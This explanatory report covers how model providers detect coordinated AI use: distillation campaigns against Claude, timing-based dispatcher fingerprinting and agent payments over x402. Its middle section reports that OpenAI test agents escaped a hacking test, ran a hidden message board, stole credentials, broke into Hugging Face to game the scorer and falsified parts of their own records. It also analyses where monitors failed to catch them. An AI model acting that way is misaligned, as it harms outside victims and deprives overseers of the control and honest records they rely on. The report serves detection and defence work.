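The largest public example of what a model provider can learn from its own request, account and payment records comes from Anthropic. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

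They wanted to use Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but these exchanges broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the company does not sell commercial access to Claude in China.

People, not AI operators, planned and directed the campaigns. But software spread the requests over thousands of accounts, and Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together and who was behind them. It would face the same task with an AI operator that held many accounts.

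### What gave each campaign away

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with just over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, which means dividing work among accounts to get more done and avoid detection. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, because such reasoning is valuable for training. Anthropic used metadata, the information that accompanies a request, to identify particular researchers at the laboratory.

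Moonshot's campaign produced more than 3.4 million exchanges. It used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made it harder to recognise as a single operation. The campaign's metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, about four fifths of the total. Anthropic identified the company from metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

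Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A report from another company is probably stronger evidence than one more signal from Anthropic's logs, because it is less likely to repeat an error in those logs.

Timing, payment methods and repeated prompts showed that accounts were linked, while metadata was the main evidence of who was behind them. Anthropic doesn't specify what the metadata contained or how many accounts each signal exposed, so the signals can't be properly ranked.

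### One prompt and twenty thousand

In Anthropic's example of the prompts it saw, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any bank or hospital might send such a prompt. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

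Suppose 400 accounts send 20,000 such prompts, an unremarkable 50 each. A provider that checks the accounts one at a time finds only 50 harmless requests in each and clears them all. If it compares the accounts, it finds 400 supposedly unrelated customers asking for the same thing in nearly the same words.

Volume doesn't reliably expose such accounts either. The February total averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, which an average GitHub Copilot user would reach in about 14 sessions, based on figures from Liu and colleagues. Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven laboratories' campaigns and includes enough detail to calculate a daily rate for four of them.

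| Laboratory | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

Six requests a day would not stand out. Moonshot's prompts would also have looked ordinary to a provider, because they were real questions from its own customers. Moonshot secretly passed these questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

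A dating-app network in the same report is closer to an AI operator, because no person wrote its chat characters' messages. In two weeks, more than 4,700 characters powered by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, most of whom presumably thought the characters were real matches. The instructions looked like those of a normal role-play service, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception.

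*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists traits that might separate a distillation account from a heavy ordinary user. The values are settings for a simulation and reflect what its designers expected, not measurements. The two kinds of account overlap in sessions per day and requests per session. The paper rates the spread of the gaps between requests as the most useful trait, with a standard deviation of about 8 seconds for distillation and 45 for the ordinary user. But the average gaps are 3 and 12 seconds, so the coefficients of variation are about 2.7 and 3.8. Both accounts are bursty, and much of the difference is that the distillation account is faster, though ordinary coding agents are fast too.

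### Accounts that take turns

Software that uses many accounts needs a rule for choosing which one sends the next request. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) calls the code that applies this rule the dispatcher. Khilar tested whether providers could recognise a dispatcher from their logs of when each request arrived and when the answer finished.

Imagine eight workers (copies of a program that each send a request, wait for the answer and then send another) sharing 40 accounts. About eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one goes quiet another soon starts. Forty unconnected customers who are each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight, but the number would vary much more. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

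R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the variances of the individual accounts

An account that is busy 20 percent of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variances of 40 such accounts add up to 6.4. If the customers are unconnected, the number of busy accounts also has a variance of 6.4, so R is 1, and the number usually lies between 3 and 13. If eight workers never pause, the number of busy accounts is always eight, so its variance and R are both 0. Real workers pause between requests, so their R is between 0 and 1. Customers who tend to be busy at the same moments, such as office staff who all start at nine, have an R above 1.

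An analyst can also use these records to estimate how many workers are running. If a group of accounts sends two requests a second and each worker takes four seconds to complete a cycle, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers. This estimate would be useful against an AI operator, because the number of accounts doesn't reveal how many copies of itself it is running. But the formula assumes that workers are always busy, and agents often stop to wait for their tools.

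Timing was most useful when Khilar already knew some of a group's accounts. In earlier work, checking the prompts' contents had identified only 12 to 31 percent of a campaign's accounts. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, Khilar could use timing to rank the other accounts on the service by how likely they were to belong to the group. For several kinds of dispatcher, this ranking placed a member above an outsider 92 to 100 percent of the time, after no more than 20 minutes of traffic. The tests included up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service's logs.

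On those commercial logs, a search without a lead failed to find rotating groups of accounts that Khilar had inserted. The detectors also flagged up to 4 percent of innocent groups chosen at random. They did find two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts with nearly identical request counts, that seemed to be sharing traffic in rotation.

Khilar can't tell from timing why accounts share a dispatcher. One test group represented a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and it looked exactly like a campaign.

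### Resold and stolen access

The laboratories mostly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models. Anthropic found one such service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. If a twentieth of an account's traffic is distillation, a baseline for that account mostly reflects other customers' activity.

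Linking the accounts through shared cards or timing might correctly show that one actor controls all 20,000, but that actor is the reseller. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To separate the reseller's customers, a provider has to look in individual requests for metadata or prompts that point to one of them.

MiniMax built a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. Another laboratory, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime didn't need a Claude account to get those transcripts, so linking accounts would not have traced them to it.

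Proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The victim of a stolen key gets the bill, so payment records point to the victim instead of the thief. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An intruder using someone else's account is the situation Anderson had in mind in 1980, and the intruder's requests can be compared with the real owner's history. Either nobody made that comparison in those three weeks or the requests didn't look different enough.

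Criminals with modest skills now use this market. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It explained that hacking frameworks had become widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks let agents carry out attacks themselves, so some of these cases may well involve AI operators. An attacker who uses a reseller leaves a record with the model provider under someone else's name.

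### Bans and replacements

Anthropic reported in February that whenever it banned one of a proxy network's accounts, a new one took its place. A mass ban also did little to stop the largest campaign it has measured, which was run by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Between May and July 2026, they made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude. They had nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and sent their traffic through household internet connections. Anthropic banned all of these accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

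Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require a customer to verify their identity. But short-lived accounts provide less evidence for attribution. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), a study of fake activity on online platforms, notes that its method depends on the same accounts taking part repeatedly and may miss disposable ones.

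By October, Anthropic was banning distillation accounts "often in less than two hours", according to a company statement that Khilar quotes. Fast bans help stop distillation, but two hours is far too short to learn an account's habits. Khilar's timing test could still work, since it needs only minutes.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that in the process Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and that it sometimes blocks legitimate requests and charges for them.

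Much of this improvement comes from protecting Claude's reasoning, which is what distillers most want, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has become equally good at recognising who is asking. That protection would probably do very little to hinder an AI operator that wants Claude to write code or send emails.

### A new model within 24 hours

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A baseline that included each account's usual model would have been wrong by the next day.

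The switch does not seem to have hidden MiniMax. Anthropic could measure the switch only because it had already linked the accounts by other means, including metadata and infrastructure. These don't have to change when a customer picks a new model, so the links between accounts lasted better than the pattern of traffic. Hundreds of accounts switching in the same hour could even be a new reason to link them, though a weaker one on a release day, when other customers are also switching.

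Customers may also respond to a defence by switching to another model or provider. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the model's safeguards got in the way, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. Much of the activity that Fable had blocked went to the other company, so a provider watching only its own logs could wrongly conclude that the activity had stopped.

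### Replies and doubts

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic has published totals and descriptions rather than its logs. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and its February post uses the campaigns to argue for American controls on chip exports.

The accused companies do not appear to have published detailed rebuttals. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation. The ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

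Some independent researchers are sceptical too. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July their complaint that nobody had shown evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February post, questions how important the technique is to Chinese progress. Anthropic could be right that the accounts belonged together and still exaggerate what the laboratories gained from them.

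OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' output, according to Just Security. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September. OpenAI has much the same commercial interest as Anthropic, but it has its own logs, so its reports add some support.

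### What would be missing with an AI operator

Anthropic identified the laboratories mostly through signs of human organisation, such as researchers' public profiles that matched their requests and MiniMax's product schedule. An AI operator working for a company might leave similar traces of the people around it. But one that had escaped its owner's control would have no colleagues or launch date, so Anthropic might have been able to group its accounts without learning who was behind them.

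Shared payment methods are partly a human habit, since they appear when a person or company pays for many accounts from a few sources. An AI operator that uses its owner's card would show the same pattern, and one that pays for itself from a single source of funds might too.

The campaigns repeated prompts because distillation needs an enormous number of similar exchanges. An AI operator that writes code, rents servers and answers email does not need them. Its copies might all start with the same standing instructions, but so did thousands of unrelated agents on Moltbook, so matching instructions would not be enough to link the copies to one operator.

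The timing pattern of a dispatcher should carry over best to AI operators, because software produces it whether a person or an AI system is in charge. But it requires a large group of busy accounts. Alibaba needed thousands of accounts to make 3 million exchanges a day, while an AI operator might need only three.

The base-rate problem also returns when there are few accounts to find. If 24,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches them all and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent customers has a precision of 96 percent. If there are ten AI operators instead, its precision is 1 percent. Anthropic's success against distillation is therefore a poor guide to how easily it would find a single operator.

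An AI operator might leave one link between accounts that a human team would not. People remember what they were doing when they lose an account, but an agent usually resends its history to the model with each request. If it continues a task from a new account, the provider may receive the same long history from two accounts that seem unrelated. Anthropic already restricts the reuse of one part of that history, Claude's encrypted reasoning. According to its support pages, on several recent models only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it again. The company introduced this check partly to stop distillers from moving transcripts to new accounts after a ban. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would also expose an AI operator that changes accounts, but a failed attempt to reuse a banned account's reasoning would be a much better lead than heavy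 activity at night.

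## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, hundreds of agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, whereas people ran the distillation campaigns. The agents kept the operation going for days and chose their own steps, which makes them a clear example of AI operators.

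Both companies later published what they had seen and when. OpenAI had raised two alerts before the attack began, but it didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Scanning inside its research network | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI | An outage, then signs of an intruder with administrator rights | Took the affected service offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
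| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals that together pointed to a break-in | Cut off the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual identity-related calls in its research systems | Began stopping the test that afternoon |
| 20 July | Both | The same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both investigations | Concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack |

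### Two alerts before the attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but gave them access to an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents had been misusing this service since the spring, partly to leave messages for each other. In late May an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.

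On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported scanning of the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the nature of the test may have influenced it. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so scanning that would be alarming on an accountant's laptop looks like part of the test. The responders had found an innocent explanation that was nearly right.

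The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After a second alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

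The monitoring had therefore worked twice. OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI also had a much easier search than a cloud company looking for ten AI operators among a million accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the July test involved tens of thousands of agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. If the total was 20,000, a detector that caught 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other agents would have flagged 693 attackers and 193 others. Its precision would have been 78 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the cloud company.

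### What Hugging Face saw

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off their network access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. A combination of signals revealed the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's longer report of 27 July, adds that several layers of security had produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face had not given them enough priority or combined them in time. Both accounts can be true if the combination became clear only near the end of the attack.

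The weekend timing probably made the intrusion worse. About two thirds of the recovered actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

Better rules for spotting individual actions might not have helped much. Elastic, a security software vendor, argues that its standard rules already cover the kinds of behaviour in this attack. A vendor would be expected to say this, but it fits Hugging Face's account of signals that went unused.

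Hugging Face could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that its attacker was an autonomous system of agents, but not who was running it. The company said in its announcement that it did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone could download. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, which The Decoder identifies as the FBI.

Hugging Face's investigation also produced a false positive. The security team first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which meant submitting large numbers of the attacker's commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A provider looking for AI operators by the content of their requests would therefore have flagged Hugging Face, the victim. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own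 machines and finished in hours what it would normally expect to take days.

### How the companies found the connection

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual identity and permission calls made in the package service's name. Agents in a later test run were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. This intrusion was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier, but OpenAI discovered its role in that attack while investigating it. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert.

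They also examined an account that agents had used to store files at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

The server's name alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim. The matching credentials were much stronger evidence, because credentials are supposed to be unique and two unrelated investigations would hardly ever find the same ones by chance. Like the metadata that helped Anthropic identify the distillers, the credentials linked the activity to an actor without anyone having to recognise the actor's habits. But each company had only part of the evidence, and they made the link only after OpenAI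 got in touch about the credentials.

The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problem behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. Counting from the alert of 27 June, the gap was 23 days, and the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face's systems during the first 14. These dates depend mainly on OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine the company's response and did not check its report.

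### Four and a half days of activity

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's daily counts add up to 17,613, the same total as in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 176 | Getting out of the test environment and setting up communications |
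| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Looking around |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Using stolen credentials to go further |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 79 | Taking data and cleaning up |

(The averages for the first and last days count only the hours between the first and last recorded actions.)

The hourly rate on Saturday was nearly seven times Friday's. An analyst who used Thursday and Friday as a baseline for this attacker would have expected about 108 actions an hour on Saturday and seen 320. The rate depended on what the agents had gained access to, so it followed no daily rhythm. Friday's low rate also fits the impression of Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report and told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously.

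The attack's average pace was not especially fast, although Hugging Face says that it ran at "machine speed". Hugging Face recovered an average of one action every 22 seconds, or every 11 seconds on the busiest day. The ordinary agents that Zheng and colleagues studied started a new request about every 8 seconds when they were using tools. This comparison is rough because an action in a security log isn't the same as a request to a model, Hugging Face may not have recovered every action, and the averages hide any bursts. Still, speed alone would not have made these agents stand out from the agents that office workers use. Their advantage was that hundreds of them could work at once through the weekend.

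Defenders could hardly have built a baseline for the attacker, because the agents were active in Hugging Face's own systems for only about 58 hours, while MITRE's example of a training period is 90 days. A baseline for each machine would have been even harder to build, because the agents worked from many short-lived environments. The agents themselves did not last long either. New groups joined on 10 and 11 July, and many stopped early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The recovered actions average only 25 per agent across 700 agents.

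During the attack, a program that the agents had placed on Hugging Face's machines checked for new instructions every five seconds, so the intervals would have had a coefficient of variation close to 0. At 720 checks an hour, an analyst looking at the right connection could have spotted the timer within minutes. But, as on Moltbook, the analyst could not have told from the timer who had set it.

The baselines that could have helped were those of the machines and accounts the agents took over. Hugging Face could know what its servers normally did before the attacker arrived. A server that processes datasets has a narrow job, so exploring the rest of the network is unusual behavior for it, whoever is responsible. OpenAI's alert of 19 July similarly concerned calls that were unusual for the package service.

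### A habit that outlived the agents

OpenAI had much longer than four and a half days to notice a pattern. Agents first left a file on the package service on 20 April, and the first message, a request for a missing file, followed on 12 May. By late June, they were using the service to tell each other how to get around the restrictions. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

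The agents on the new board were not the ones that had written the first messages in May. Many ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use. The other model involved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the internal model for improvised communication, so the habit probably persisted in the model after each agent's run ended.

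This case differs from Moltbook, where the regular habits came from the software around the model. Here the agents kept leaving messages after OpenAI rebuilt the service, but in a different way. Someone looking for one particular kind of message would have had to start again after the rebuild, but could have recognised the behaviour both times by looking for any contact between agents that were supposed to work alone.

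The agents' exercises gave another clue. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI found this afterwards, but a company could use the same information in advance to decide which agents to check first. In a test with known failures, a company has much more reason to check an agent that has spent a long time on an exercise nobody can solve than one that is merely busy.

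An automatic baseline might have hidden the misuse. A 90-day baseline ending on 8 July would have started on 9 April, only 11 days before agents left their first file. Misuse was occasional at first, but by July much of it would have counted as normal. Counting messages would not have been enough either. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant while the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

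The model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym also depended on how OpenAI had set it up. In later tests, the tendency fell more than a hundredfold when agents used ChatGPT's software and standing instructions instead of the lighter research setup. A profile of how a model behaves in a commercial product could therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a laboratory. Hugging Face could not have had a profile of this model anyway, because OpenAI had never released it.

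### Nothing to buy and nobody to sign up

The agents ran on processors that OpenAI had already assigned to the test, so they did not have to rent a server, choose a provider or pay a bill. Telemetry from those processors would have shown inference, which OpenAI had authorised. A heavy load would not have looked suspicious either, because the test deliberately allowed some agents far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers get.

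Outside OpenAI, the agents mostly used accounts and machines that belonged to other people:

- They found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.
- From 9 to 13 July they stored files in the account of a customer of Organization 1, whose credentials had also leaked onto the internet.
- They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and worked from there. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.
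- Once they were inside Hugging Face, they used its machines as well.

An investigator who followed these companies' account records would have found a genuine customer who had done nothing wrong. Identity checks at sign-up would have confirmed that the customers were who they claimed to be. The resellers of Claude opened some accounts of their own, which Anthropic could examine as new customers, but these agents took over accounts that might have had years of innocent history.

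Much of the remaining traffic went through free public websites. As noze points out, these sites have excellent reputations, so a security tool that blocks suspicious addresses would have let the traffic through.

Agents did try to open some accounts. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation outside researchers published in September, reports that they tried to build programs to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups. A series of failed CAPTCHAs in a website's logs might have been a small clue. But the agents could carry out the attack with the accounts they had already found.

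They also created accounts inside OpenAI. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts from the package service on 20 July, and one such account had already helped to reveal the intrusion on 5 July. No outside company could have seen these accounts, but OpenAI could have found them by comparing the service's administrators with a list of the people approved for that access. That check needs no baseline and would have produced very few false alarms.

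Agents came closest to making a purchase on 19 July, when they used stolen credentials to create new network services in OpenAI's cloud account. The cloud provider presumably recorded these as an order from OpenAI, a customer so large that a few more network services would not be unusual.

The owners of the borrowed accounts had the best chance of noticing something. If a customer of Organization 1 normally uploads one software package a month, five days of strangers' files should stand out, but only if someone has built a baseline for such a quiet account and checks it within those five days. Even a baseline might not have helped with the application on Modal, because it existed to run code that other people submitted, so unfamiliar code was normal.

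Cloud companies following a rule to look for new customers or unusually large orders would have missed all of this. The company that assigns computing power to an AI system is much better placed to notice how the system uses it. In this case that company was OpenAI, which also ran the models and the test, so it did not have the gaps in visibility that normally arise when different companies provide the model and the compute. It still took more than three weeks after its first alert to reach the right conclusion.

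### What the agents' own records add

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 complete records of agents' work, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board.

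Messages peaked on 11 July, the day from which Hugging Face recovered the most actions. The two companies collected their records separately, so the match is good evidence that both sets describe the same operation. By that afternoon, about 60 percent of the material on the board concerned the attack.

The messages also show that the agents had some organisation. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a second name that OpenAI has withheld, gave out about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had work that traced back to it. Someone who could see only who wrote to whom might have identified this agent as important, as radio analysts did with military headquarters. But only OpenAI had the messages, and Hugging Face could see the results of the assignments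 but not where they came from.

It is harder to say whether the agents were one actor. They ran separately, on two models and with different exercises, and they joined and left during the operation. Yet some risked their own exercises to find out things that would help the rest. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the package service. An investigator who treated each agent as a separate suspect would have had 700 short and mostly uninteresting files. It makes more sense to treat the message board and all the agents using it as the target, much as Flynn and colleagues described tracking an insurgent's whole network.

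OpenAI's account of the motive emphasizes the agents' search for solutions to their exercises, while the independent researchers, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Either motive was too unusual for an outsider to guess from the pattern of activity. The intruder stole credentials and copied private data, as a criminal would, so Hugging Face reasonably treated it as one.

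The agents treated the scorer as a threat, which gave them a reason to falsify their own records. In about 7 percent of the records that the independent researchers evaluated, an agent had made it look in places as if it had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, but an investigator should prefer logs that the agent cannot write to.

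The three independent researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove information from their report before publication, though the researchers state that, apart from the cases they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

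OpenAI's commercial products have a stronger safeguard, a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, but it was not running during the test. OpenAI later tried it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This suggests that reading what an agent does is far more effective than monitoring when it acts or how much it does. But OpenAI tried the reviewer only on agents it already knew had misbehaved, so it measured the detection rate and not the false-positive rate. In a hacking test, where thousands of well-behaved agents are also writing attacks, the false-positive rate would determine whether people kept taking the alerts seriously.

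## Payments made by AI agents

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an AI operator that rents its own computing power has to pay for it, and whoever processes the payment has a record of it. If the operator pays in cryptocurrency, much of that record is public.

The best-documented system for payments by AI agents is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025 so that programs could pay for web services. Buyers usually pay in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar (a stablecoin). A blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, records each payment. The buyer doesn't need an account or a card, only a wallet, which is a secret key with a public address. Most studies of x402 look at Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed.

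### One payment, step by step

Coinbase's *How x402 Works* and PayAI's *x402 Reference* explain how an agent might buy one cent's worth of data:

1. The agent's program asks a server for the data.
2. The server replies with the web's little-used "402 Payment Required" code, a price and an address to pay.
3. The program signs an authorisation with the wallet's key. It contains both addresses, the amount, a period of about a minute in which it is valid, and a random number that stops anyone from using it twice.
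4. The program repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
5. The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and the wallet's balance.
6. The server prepares the data. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
7. The server sends the data and a reference number for the payment.

| Who keeps the record | What it can contain | What is missing |
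|---|---|---|
| Seller | The request, its time, the sender's IP address, the wallet address and the price | Who controls the wallet |
| Facilitator | Both wallet addresses, the amount, the time and sometimes the web address of the service | The buyer's IP address and purpose |
| Public ledger | Both wallet addresses, the amount, the time and the facilitator's address | What the buyer bought, and any name |

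Nobody in this chain has to know who the buyer is. As a facilitator, Coinbase screens the payer and the recipient against American sanctions lists and other risk signals before it settles a payment, but anyone can run a facilitator. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks like any other authorised transfer of USDC on the ledger, so researchers have to use lists of known facilitators to identify x402 payments.

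### Many payments, few buyers

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total and about 32 cents on average. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports an estimate by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that more than 87 percent of x402 payments were under 10 cents. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives a median payment of $0.0012 for one x402 service on Base.

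The payments came from 491,587 wallets, but 112 of those wallets made more than half of them. When Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that had the same unusual source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses, three operators accounted for more than half of the payments. They also sorted the payments by where the money went.

| Category | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
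| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reached someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator, lnpay, sent 31.6 million payments from its own wallets to a central one, which returned 98 percent of the money to the wallet that had funded the senders. Public rankings order services by number of payments, and facilitators were covering the network fees, so anyone could climb the rankings almost for free. When Coinbase started charging for each payment in January 2026, the daily total had its largest lasting fall.

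Only the first category is proven to be artificial. The internal payments might be a payment company's own bookkeeping for real customers, though Ling and colleagues argue that they still can't count as independent purchases. The researchers could trace only $187,861 of the unattributed money to a service in x402's main catalogue.

Other counts use different rules but also fall after filtering. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains. The value fell by about half after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

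Fictitious payments complicate pattern-of-life analysis because the most stable activity on the network comes from wallets that aren't really buying anything. The median wallet behind these payments was active for 220 days, while 73 percent of all paying wallets were active for only one day. New wallets also start spending too quickly for anyone to observe them first. Chainalysis put the median time from first deposit to first payment at 73 days in late 2025 and 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026.

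### Agent, script or person?

None of these studies measured how accurately payment behaviour separates AI agents from scripts. Hodge points out that anyone can write a script that follows the same steps and leaves an identical record, and so gives a range instead of a single estimate:

- A permissive test counted wallets whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. These made up 7.5 percent of the $25.6 million left after screening, or about $1.9 million.
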